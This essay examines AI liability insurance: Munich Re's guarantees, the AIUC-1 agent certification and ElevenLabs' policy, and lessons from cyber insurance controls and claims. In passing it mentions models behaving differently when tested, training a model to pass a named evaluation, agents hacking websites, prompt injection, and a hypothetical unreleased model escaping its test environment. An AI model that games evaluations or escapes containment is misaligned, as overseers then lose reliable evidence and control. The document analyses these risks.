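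Many products now run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update at any time. Munich Re would monitor the performance of these products continuously, and could raise the fee, loosen the threshold or pause the guarantee if the underlying model got worse. These options protect the insurer, but the customer could lose cover because of a change it had no say in, just when errors become more likely.

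Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also show why judging models by their number of errors can favor a riskier one. In American breast cancer screening, a missed cancer that leads to a lawsuit costs close to $1 million on average, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. Tuning a model to make as few errors as possible gives the two equal weight. In their mammography study, a model tuned this way had up to four times the tail risk (the average loss in the worst cases) of one tuned to limit that risk.

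They propose that the insurer write the safer setting into the contract. This is among the most direct links anyone has suggested between insurance and safety, because the insurer can calculate what the precaution is worth. It works only if the insurer can see and enforce the setting, and if the model has a single setting that matters so much. They also find that a strict rule can leave companies worse off if their own setting is only partly in line with the safer one, so they suggest allowing some flexibility.

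### Ten thousand clean tests

Munich Re calls this approach suited to "high frequency, low severity events" and contrasts it with traditional cover for catastrophic loss. The insurer of a fraud detector can base its price on a count of many small failures. A disaster that has never happened is hard to price because there are no past cases to count.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that gives at least a 5 percent chance of no failures is about 3/n. Statisticians call this rate the 95 percent upper bound. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

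That would be a good result for a product with a few thousand users. Over a billion uses, though, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the test can't rule out either figure. To bring the bound down to one failure per billion uses, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

When the risk is that a widely used model will cause a catastrophe at some point in a year, each trial is a year rather than a single use. Five years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of about 45 percent on the annual risk. The actual risk may be much lower, but such a short record isn't enough to set a premium.

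Even these bounds are too generous, because they assume independent trials. Leung and colleagues' six criteria for an insurable risk include independent losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and the absence of deliberate acts. Everyday prediction errors meet these criteria reasonably well, but catastrophes caused by AI could fail all three.

Even one model's errors may not be independent. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about a company that used AI to value houses. When prices dropped, the model didn't adjust, so many of its valuations were wrong for the same reason, and the company lost more than $300 million.

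Errors can also coincide across models from different companies. Two researchers at Munich Re and one at its subsidiary HSB simulated this with real-world data and found substantial combined risks, particularly where models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying general-purpose model (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*). Munich Re therefore caps its total exposure to fraud detectors and tries to spread its copyright policies over several underlying models. Trout and colleagues think the risk of correlated losses is low for now, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly. They say actuarial methods help least with pricing this risk.

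Deliberate attacks make a measured failure rate even less useful. Random testing estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one. Suppose one request in ten billion makes a model produce something dangerous. Ten thousand random requests will almost certainly miss it, but anyone who finds it can reuse it and share it. Munich Re suggests simulating large numbers of privacy attacks and using their success rate to estimate losses. This would work for known attacks, but Bärnreuther points out that a new one can be tried on every insured model at once.

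The damage also depends on factors the test doesn't measure, such as where the system is used. The test records a wrong instruction as the same error whether it appears in a draft email, where it may do nothing, or in the control room of a chemical plant, where it may do a great deal of harm.

### Does a good error record say anything about catastrophe?

An insurer can learn about a company from its AI system's performance record. To keep errors below 2 percent for several years, a developer needs people who write decent tests, watch the system in use and have the authority to switch it off. Those people would also be useful if the system began to do something much worse. According to Mondaq, insurers already look for evidence of such practices, including testing protocols, performance monitoring, audit trails and procedures for escalating a problem. The most informative part of the record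 may be how the company handled its bad months. A developer that spotted the change in hotel bookings within a day and had a new model running by the end of the week has shown that it can find and fix problems quickly, which an insurer couldn't tell from its average error rate.

The record may be a poor guide to catastrophes, which mostly have different causes from routine mistakes. The refund company from the earlier example could reduce its agent's mistakes to one in a thousand and learn nothing about whether an intruder could turn the agent against the shop. In some of the recent incidents in the Journal's article, agents hacked into websites, which an accuracy score wouldn't have predicted.

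A model's test record may also be a poor guide to how a more capable successor will behave. A model that can't write a working computer virus will pass any number of tests for whether it releases one, because it lacks the ability. The developer's next model may have that ability. A frontier developer that replaces its main model every few months therefore has to keep starting a new record.

A poor record on small errors is a useful warning, because a company that can't keep track of them probably won't catch a rare and serious one. A good record should make an underwriter only slightly more comfortable, because she can't tell from it whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. For a $10 billion loss, the expected cost is $10 million a year at the first rate and $10,000 at the second.

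### Could a test result trigger the payment?

Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum when an agreed measurement crosses a threshold, whatever the actual damage, which avoids some of the work of assessing losses. A farmer might receive $50,000 if the local weather station records less than 200 millimetres of rain between April and August. The farmer can't influence the reading, an outside body publishes it, and dry summers tend to ruin crops. Some catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster losses to investors, work the same way.

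Munich Re describes the Mosaic policy as having a "parametric-like structure", since a missed accuracy target triggers the claim. Accuracy is measured on real work, where each error is already close to a loss. A payment triggered by a model evaluation would instead depend on results from a test run under controlled conditions.

Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, doubts that evaluations are ready to be used for pricing. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, he points out that the rate at which a model makes things up changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it. Firms such as Armilla and AIUC also insure the systems they evaluate, so their results aren't independent. Proeve quotes a June 2026 Gallagher Re report, which found that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and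 are not fit for that purpose". He would like an independent body to do the measuring, much as credit rating agencies do for lenders.

A contract could deal with some of this by naming the questions, the evaluator and the model version. But the developer could then train its model to pass that particular test, and some models behave differently when they are being tested, neither of which is a problem when insuring against rain.

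Evaluation scores are also hard to connect to losses. Suppose a policy paid $100 million if an evaluation showed that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Nobody would have been hurt yet, and the developer would collect the money for having built a dangerous model. A disaster could also happen while every score looked fine, and the policy would then pay nothing. Insurers call this mismatch between payouts and losses basis risk.

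A better trigger might be how many hours a major AI provider's service is down, since outsiders can measure downtime and it clearly costs the provider's customers money. That would cover an outage but not harm from what a model says or does. A trigger based on deaths or injuries would come closer to the catastrophes people worry about, but somebody would still have to decide whether AI had caused them, and parametric insurance is supposed to avoid disputes of that kind.

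Evaluations make more sense as a condition of cover than as a trigger for payouts, because a bad result would then cost the developer money. An insurer could withhold cover from a new model until it passed, or raise the premium after a bad result, much as Munich Re would reprice a guarantee when an underlying model gets worse.

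## How do insurers' own AI safety standards link audits to coverage?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, makes evaluations a condition of coverage. It has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests agents against it, and certifies those that pass. Companies can then buy insurance for their certified agents.

### What AIUC-1 requires

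AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, reproduces the standard's text. The standard has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from other customers |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
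| Safety | 12 | Test the system before releasing it |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for outputs that harm a customer |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

Under each requirement, the text lists measures that a company "should" take and others that it "may" take. Which requirements apply depends on the agent's abilities, its design and where it works. At least five requirements are optional. Surprisingly, these include a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review and a way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent. However, AIUC separately asks for failure plans and suggests that these include a way to freeze the system.

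AIUC's filing includes an example similar to the refund company's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company must show that the agent can use only approved tools, that it has limits on how often or how much it can pay, and that logs record its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break those rules. Human approval for sensitive actions, which halved the risk in the earlier example, is only a supplemental measure, so the refund company could apparently pass without it.

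An outside auditor, accredited by AIUC, reviews each applicant's policies and technical safeguards once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself every quarter and decides whether to issue the certificate. The standard calls for the quarterly tests to cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, risks specific to the customer, made-up answers and misuse of tools. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

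AIUC also revises the standard every quarter to reflect new capabilities, research and incidents, according to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation. Some revisions only reorganize the requirements, as when AIUC merged two into others in early 2026. The July 2026 release contains detailed requirements for agents that write software. These agents should keep passwords and access keys out of the code they produce, write database queries in a form that resists common attacks, and check that any software package they recommend exists, since an attacker can publish malware under a package name that models tend to invent.

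Quarterly revision suits a technology that changes this fast. It also leaves AIUC little time to learn whether last quarter's requirements prevented any losses.

### ElevenLabs, from audit to policy

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents for work such as customer support and sales, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC modelled the tests on documented failures, including made-up answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. According to ElevenLabs, the results gave insurers the risk profile they needed, and the insurers agreed to cover the agents.

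The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from made-up answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. Traditional insurers back it, so they presumably carry most of the risk. ElevenLabs' announcement omits their names and the policy's limit, premium, deductible and exclusions. AIUC sells cover of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought less. It is also unclear who can claim, because the announcement describes ElevenLabs as having the policy, while a separate ElevenLabs guide describes cover for the agents its customers deploy.

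Passing the audit made the insurance available, but ElevenLabs doesn't say whether a better result would have lowered the premium. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores to set premiums, which would reward companies for exceeding the minimum, but this industry-wide recommendation isn't evidence of how this policy was priced.

The tests average only about 417 per category. If the agents had passed all 417 tests in one category, the formula from the previous section would give an upper bound of about 0.7 percent on their failure rate. At that rate, there would be about 21,000 failures if each of the more than three million agents run by ElevenLabs' customers faced that kind of situation once. The real rate is probably much lower, because testers try hard to break the agents and most callers don't. But ElevenLabs doesn't report how many tests its agents failed, so outsiders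 can't do this calculation properly.

The certificate may do more good through ElevenLabs' customers. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform begin up to 75 percent of the way to certification, and that one customer got its property-inquiry agent certified in four weeks. Small companies thus get safeguards they might never have built themselves, though they also share any weakness in those safeguards.

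### Does an insurer write a better standard?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a financial reason to find out which precautions work, because they lose money when a client's AI system harms someone. Insurers also have a reason to drop useless precautions, because paperwork drives customers away. Firms that sell AI assurance services, such as audits and tests, have reputations to protect but usually lose no money when a client's system causes harm. By some estimates, Britain has more than 500 of these firms, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation service.

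The alternative is an auditor that the audited company chooses and pays. Most software companies that sell to big businesses know this arrangement from SOC 2, a common audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Such an auditor loses clients if it is too strict but may not suffer for years if it is too lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the companies they rated paid them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

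AIUC-1 keeps part of this arrangement, since each company still picks its own auditor from those AIUC has accredited. AIUC's tests provide a second check, but AIUC is partly testing its own advice. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff look for gaps in a company's safeguards before the audit and then help the company close them.

Zeltser reports a broader criticism from Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It earns more if more companies pass. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance counteracts this incentive, because losses on certified agents would directly hurt AIUC.

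That reply holds only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. Kvist himself says "leading insurers" offer the cover. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC has raised $15 million, less than a third of one claim at the $50 million limit. Other insurers must therefore be carrying most of the risk on its larger policies.

Suppose the refund company refuses to add its human check and AIUC certifies it anyway. The company pays the lower premium of $200,000, which allows for $100,000 a year in expected claims, but its true expected claims are $200,000 a year. Suppose also that AIUC earns a hypothetical $50,000 a year from the certification. This example leaves out AIUC's costs and any commission on the policy.

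| Share of claims that AIUC bears | AIUC's share of the extra claims | AIUC's gain or loss from passing the company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $10,000 | +$40,000 |
| 0% | $0 | +$50,000 |

In this example, leniency loses AIUC money only if it bears more than half the claims. A commission on the premium would raise that threshold. A company considering an AIUC-1 certificate should ask what share of claims AIUC bears, because the argument for insurer-written standards depends on it.

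The insurers behind the policies are probably a stronger check, because they pay the claims and can stop accepting AIUC's certificates if too many certified agents fail. But they could take a long time to notice lax certification. Among 100 companies like the refund company, strict certification would lead to about two claims a year and lax certification to about four. Even lax certification would lead to two claims or fewer in almost one year out of four. A start-up under pressure to grow might reasonably worry more about this year's sales than about insurers eventually noticing.

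Claims can also improve a standard by showing which precautions failed, and access to them should be an insurer's main advantage over an ordinary standards body. Trout and colleagues' best example is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American insurers' malpractice claims against anaesthesiologists. Researchers used the claims to develop new safety measures, and deaths and premiums both fell. AIUC-1 takes account of public incidents, but AIUC can't yet have many claims of its own. Trout and colleagues also warn that claims data will lose its value quickly, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

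AIUC also accredits its auditors itself, whereas those who certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, answer to separate accreditation bodies. But BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), Schellman and Sensiba, which offer the audits, are established firms, and this gives buyers some comfort. Companies can add their certificate to a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

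AIUC discloses its commercial interest in selling assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1. If AIUC's tests miss a new kind of attack, many certified agents could be vulnerable at once, and the insurers that trusted the certificates would face the claims together.

Zeltser has narrower complaints too. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company can decide which of its systems count as agents and which to submit. A customer might see the certificate and assume it covers a tool or model version that nobody tested. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the Safety and Society domains. Zeltser still treats an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's safeguards. That seems fair, since an imperfect test every three months is more useful than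 a yearly questionnaire, whatever the tester's motives.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the factory mutuals

AIUC presents Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as its model. Insurers founded UL in 1894, when they were having to pay for fires caused by electrical equipment. UL studied the hazards, wrote standards and certified products. Insurers came to use its mark to decide what they would cover, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law.

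UL sold no insurance itself, but the fire insurers that created it would have paid for its mistakes, so they had a strong reason to keep it strict. AIUC, however, started with venture capital and has to persuade insurers to trust it.

New England's factory mutuals were insurers owned and run by the mill owners they insured. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his mill safer from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but it refused. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded a company to insure one another. It inspected members' mills and favoured careful owners. If an inspector passed a dangerous mill and it burned, the other owners paid for the fire. Lenient inspections could therefore cost the mutual's owners money in a way that they may not cost AIUC's owners.

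Both precedents involve technologies that changed little after testing. A lamp that passed UL's tests would behave much the same five years later, but an AI agent can change overnight when its developer updates the model. AIUC therefore recommends reassessing the affected safeguards after any important change, such as a new model, tool or permission. Between tests, though, customers depend on the audited company to notice and report such changes.

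### AIUC's case for a bigger market

In their July 2026 paper on the agent economy, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they worked together on standards, data and contracts. AIUC estimates that if they don't, slower AI adoption could cost the United States about $200 billion in GDP over a decade.

AIUC started from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI will raise American GDP by up to 5.4 percent over ten years. It assumed that GDP would otherwise reach about $36.6 trillion, which makes the full gain almost $2 trillion. AIUC then compared a high and a low score for the country on the IMF's index of readiness for AI. It didn't have the IMF's full model, so it assumed that the gain would change in proportion to the score. The resulting $200 billion is about a tenth of the full gain. The larger problem is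 that a country's readiness depends on much more than insurance, so the calculation can't show how much of the $200 billion insurers would preserve.

The paper also describes a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and reduces American GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of that loss would come from insurers withdrawing cover, companies halting AI adoption and investors pulling out in response. Terrorism insurance collapsed in a similar way after the September 11 attacks, which held up large construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. The direct damage estimate is at least plausible, but the GDP loss depends on how badly everyone panics, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

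News coverage drew attention to two of the paper's more than 30 authors, Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic and Adrien Ecoffet of OpenAI. According to a note in the paper, the authors other than Trout don't necessarily endorse all of it, and neither do their employers, so it shouldn't be read as the two developers' position on insurance. Its argument does fit the developers' interests, since businesses would buy more AI agents if they could insure them. It also fits the interests of the insurers and brokers among the authors, who would sell the policies.

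Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani responded that businesses can't adopt AI until they know someone has measured and managed the risk. His response gives a reason to want the product but doesn't address whether AIUC has exaggerated the danger. The warning about unpriced AI risk in ordinary policies has better support than the GDP figures.

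### Does AIUC-1 reach frontier developers?

AIUC-1 applies to particular agents, so a frontier developer could presumably seek a certificate for its coding assistant. The auditor would examine the assistant as a product, along with the company's procedures for running it.

A few of AIUC-1's 51 requirements cover the underlying model. Companies should restrict access to training data and model settings, and limit the number of queries so that outsiders can't copy a model from its answers. They may also check that nobody has tampered with the model's files. These are sensible precautions for any software business. None of the requirements covers how a developer trains a frontier model, what it lets the model do inside the company before release, or how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a foreign intelligence service. If an unreleased model escaped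 from a developer's test environment and attacked another company, that failure would fall outside what an AIUC-1 audit examines.

The standard addresses catastrophic misuse in its two Society requirements, one on cyberattacks and the other on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main evidence for both is the model developer's own test results. A company that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model can pass those results along. AIUC could make the requirements more demanding by insisting on independent tests of the underlying model. Developers would then have a commercial reason to allow the tests, because their customers couldn't get certified without them.

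AIUC's partner insurers have little financial reason to ask for that. The most they can lose on a policy is its limit, so a $50 million policy costs them no more in a $50 billion catastrophe than in a $50 million accident. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails. That would protect insurers from correlated losses, but it would also remove their reason to check whether a frontier developer was careful, because they would pay nothing when its carelessness caused the loss.

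## Did cyber insurers' security requirements make policyholders safer?

For more than twenty years, insurers have sold cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures. At first they faced the same problems AI insurers face now: few past claims to learn from, a changing technology, and the danger that one fault would hit thousands of customers at once. After a run of heavy losses, they began refusing to cover companies that lacked certain precautions, as many people hope AI insurers will do.

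### From stolen data to ransomware

The first cyber policies mostly covered stolen personal data. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that state laws made companies report such thefts, so insurers could count them. Companies rarely had to report other attacks, and most kept quiet about them for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers judged applicants by sending them long questionnaires about their security.

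Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them, became more frequent and more costly from 2019. Insurers hadn't expected this and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some companies could hardly find cover.

The table uses data on US-based insurers from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. The last column is premiums divided by policies.

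| Year | Premiums | Policies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

More than half of the policies in 2024 were small add-ons to other insurance, so a company buying a full cyber policy paid far more than the $1,621 average.

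As prices rose, insurers also became choosier. Marsh listed 12 security measures, or "controls", and insurers were more likely to refuse a company that lacked any of them. They included multi-factor authentication, tested backups, and endpoint detection and response, which is software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. More insurers began to require multi-factor authentication after criminals shut down the largest American oil pipeline in May 2021, according to JD Supra (2022). Insurance Journal (2022) reported that most insurers required it by August 2022.

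Prices have since come down. The NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that cyber insurance rates worldwide fell 22 percent from their peak in mid-2022. In the United States, the first quarter of 2026 was the eighth in a row with price cuts, according to figures from the credit rating agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). (The NAIC dates the first cut to the end of 2024, about six months later than AM Best's count implies.)

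It is less clear whether the American market is growing again. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports premiums of $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, but AM Best attributes most of the rise to one insurer moving business into the country from abroad. Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch puts growth at nearly 11 percent and attributes it to a surge in the number of policies.

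Insurers can lower prices without loosening their security requirements. Trout wrote in January 2026 that insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. Some also scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

### Did companies adopt the controls?

Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, asks clients hundreds of questions about their security and reports the answers in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Of the companies, 96 percent used hardening tools, which enforce secure settings across their systems, and 82 percent had advanced endpoint security. Only 24 percent aimed to fix high-severity software flaws within a week.

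These figures don't show what the same companies did before insurers began requiring security measures, or what uninsured companies did. Companies that fill in a broker's security questionnaire probably care more about security than most. Fear of ransomware also persuaded some companies to adopt security measures without pressure from insurers.

Still, companies that couldn't get the cover they needed in 2022 without multi-factor authentication had an obvious reason to install it. The requirements very likely led some companies to add controls, but we can't tell from the data how many.

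The companies also graded themselves, and a company can say yes to a question about a control that it has only partly installed.

### A wrong answer on the form

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. When it applied to the insurer Travelers for coverage in March 2022, it disclosed the attack and said it had improved its security. *Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023), a guide by a lawyer who advises policyholders, describes what happened next.

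ICS's president signed a form stating that the company required multi-factor authentication for web-based email, for all remote access, and for administrators' access to its servers and other equipment. According to Travelers, the form also listed these controls as a requirement for a policy. Travelers sold ICS a policy with a $1 million limit for $22,193. Fifty-one days after coverage began, criminals attacked ICS again. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had been using multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall.

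Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers sued in July, saying it would not have issued the policy if it had known. In August the two sides agreed that the policy was void from the start, so ICS lost its coverage for the attack. No judge ruled on whether ICS had lied.

ICS may simply have misunderstood. It did have multi-factor authentication on one device, and it had named its chief executive and president as the people in charge of its network security. Travelers also seems to have overlooked a warning in the main application, where ICS answered "N/A" when asked whether it required multi-factor authentication for remote access, although it answered yes on the separate form.

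Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on the threat of losing cover to keep applicants honest, but here that threat didn't get the control installed. An inspection before the sale might have led ICS to install it before the attack. But an insurer saves money by skipping inspections, and it may still avoid paying the claim if the form is wrong. The cancellation could also have hurt outsiders, since a customer with a claim against ICS could then have collected only from ICS, not from its insurer.

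One lawsuit doesn't show how many companies give wrong answers. In *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, Lawton (2022) thought the lawsuit might lead underwriters to rely less on what applicants say about themselves.

### Did the controls prevent attacks?

Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers to their American insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021, including incidents that required no payment from the insurer. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

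| Control | Ratio | Companies with the control | Fall in incidents if all had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening tools | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Software that limits administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails every year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |

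The first two columns of numbers are Marsh McLennan's. The last is calculated from them with the formula 1 − 1/(1 + s(R − 1)), where R is the ratio and s is the share of companies without the control. This attributes the entire difference in incidents to the control, which surely overstates its effect. Companies that fix flaws quickly probably do many other things well, and Marsh McLennan warns that it tested each control in isolation.

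The last column shows why an effective control can be a poor condition of cover. Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but nearly every company already had it, so requiring it would change little. Requiring a rule that flaws be fixed within a week could prevent far more incidents, because three-quarters of companies didn't have one, but it would also cost more and annoy more customers.

Multi-factor authentication, one of the controls that insurers asked about most, did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote access had a ratio of only 1.25. The ratios for administrators' accounts and sensitive data were 0.85 and 0.84, which means that companies with the control had slightly more incidents. This is probably because large companies use it more and criminals also attack them more, or because companies install it after an attack. Companies that required it for all three did better, with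 a ratio of 1.44, or about 31 percent fewer incidents than companies without it. An insurer that asked only one yes-or-no question about multi-factor authentication would therefore have learned very little about a company's risk.

The ratios come without margins of error, which matters most for hardening. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 companies in a dataset had no hardening tools. If four of those 40 had an incident, compared with 2 percent of the rest, the ratio would be about 5. If only two of the 40 had an incident, it would be about 2.5.

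Marsh McLennan also arranges cyber insurance and sells security advice, so it benefits when companies believe that controls work. Because it was telling clients to adopt multi-factor authentication, its weak result for that control is more credible.

Its later research found smaller effects. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. TechIntelPro reports that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication reduced the likelihood of a breach by 9 percent compared with the standard kind. Both findings still come from comparing companies that chose their own precautions. To measure the effect of a requirement, an insurer would have to impose it on only some customers, ideally chosen at random.

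Market-wide trends don't show whether the requirements made policyholders safer, either. Claims in the United States rose almost 40 percent in 2024, to nearly 50,000, although the number of policies hardly changed and most insurers had been requiring better security for at least two years. But insurers paid nothing on about three-quarters of the claims they closed that year, and nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without the controls.

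The controls may also have reduced what attacks cost victims without making them less frequent. A company with good backups can refuse to pay a ransom. The average ransom paid by Aon's American clients fell 77 percent in 2024, which the NAIC attributes to better controls and better negotiating. However, claims data from the insurer Chubb, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), show that the average claim stayed stable for small businesses but rose considerably for mid-sized companies and even more for large ones, partly because of the cost of privacy lawsuits.

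Cyber insurers probably persuaded some companies to adopt security controls, and the controls probably helped somewhat, but there is no reliable estimate of the size of either effect. Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion that insurers' efforts were largely ineffective at reducing their customers' exposure is stronger than these numbers support.

### Why insurers didn't learn more from attacks

Cyber insurers often don't know which precautions fail, partly because of lawyers, though an insurer with thousands of claims ought to know. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with attacks, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators.

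After a cyberattack, a company usually hires a lawyer, who hires the investigators. When investigators work for the lawyer, American law often lets the company keep their findings out of a later lawsuit. Sharing the findings with others can forfeit this protection, so lawyers frequently refuse to give insurers anything in writing. Many lawyers also tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and lawyers increasingly ask them not to write a final report. One investigator recalled answering to a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for card payments.

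Insurers helped create this problem. Legal costs were among the largest expenses in early data breaches, so insurers brought in lawyers at the start to reduce them. They kept doing this for ransomware attacks, even though lawsuits were less common. As a result, an insurer trying to save money on one claim can lose information that would have prevented later ones.

The interviews show how this happens but not how often. Lawyers do run a large share of investigations, though. Schwarcz and colleagues cite figures from CrowdStrike showing that the security company worked under an outside lawyer in 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

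Marsh McLennan's method avoids part of the problem by using answers that companies gave before they were attacked. It can show that companies with a control had fewer incidents, but not whether the control was working at the time of an attack or whether the intruder came in by another route.

Trout accepts that lawyers have sometimes stopped companies from learning from attacks. He thinks only the law can fix this, by requiring companies to disclose more and clarifying who is liable.

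### Did safer companies pay less?

If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, the requirements mostly did not make policyholders safer. They say insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Questionnaires often miss how a company has set up its controls, as with ICS, so an underwriter can't judge its security well enough to price it. Closer inspection would help, but competition between insurers discourages it. A company that spends more on security may then see little change in its premium, while its insurer keeps much of the benefit.

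To test whether a particular control lowers premiums, someone would need to compare similar companies with and without it. Marsh McLennan and the NAIC both say that underwriters view good security favorably, but neither says how large the discount is. An outside measure of security could make such discounts easier to offer. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* found that security ratings by Bitsight, which sells security data to insurers and others, correlated with incidents. Underwriters could therefore use the ratings to set prices, but the finding doesn't show that they do.

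Market-wide swings in premiums must have hidden any modest discount for better security from policyholders. A company that installed every recommended control in 2021 could easily have paid more in 2022 than in 2020, because everyone's premiums were rising. A company that was careless about security and renewed in 2025 probably got a price cut.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. He cites their loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, and gives 40 to 60 percent as a typical target. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion and WannaCry about $60 million, yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4 percent. Even among insurers with the largest and most complex policies, only the worst few had ratios above 100 percent between 2015 and 2017, and they usually recovered within a year or two.

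The 2017 loss ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. On Trout's own scale, a ratio below 40 percent suggests that insurers charged too much. The ratio also can't include most of the insured losses from NotPetya. American insurers collected $2.25 billion in cyber premiums in 2019, and 32.4 percent of even that amount would be only about $730 million. Most of the $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of policy, such as property insurance, or on insurers abroad.

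Trout blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on COVID, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. COVID surely made the losses worse, but ransomware attacks had begun to surge in 2019. Loss ratios later returned to normal, which he takes as support for his explanation. But premiums had more than doubled by then, which would have lowered the ratios even if nobody's security had improved.

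In 2025 the American loss ratio was 53 percent, above 50 percent for the first time since the ransomware surge but still within Trout's range. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best still considers cyber insurance profitable worldwide. So Trout is right that insurers haven't misjudged total losses badly for long, though they have protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

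An insurer can collect the right total in premiums without rewarding any company for being careful. Suppose it covers 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, all with the same revenue.

| | Each careful company | Each careless company | Insurer's loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10,000 | $30,000 | |
| Premium if everyone pays the same | $40,000 | $40,000 | 50% |
| Premium if price follows risk | $20,000 | $60,000 | 50% |

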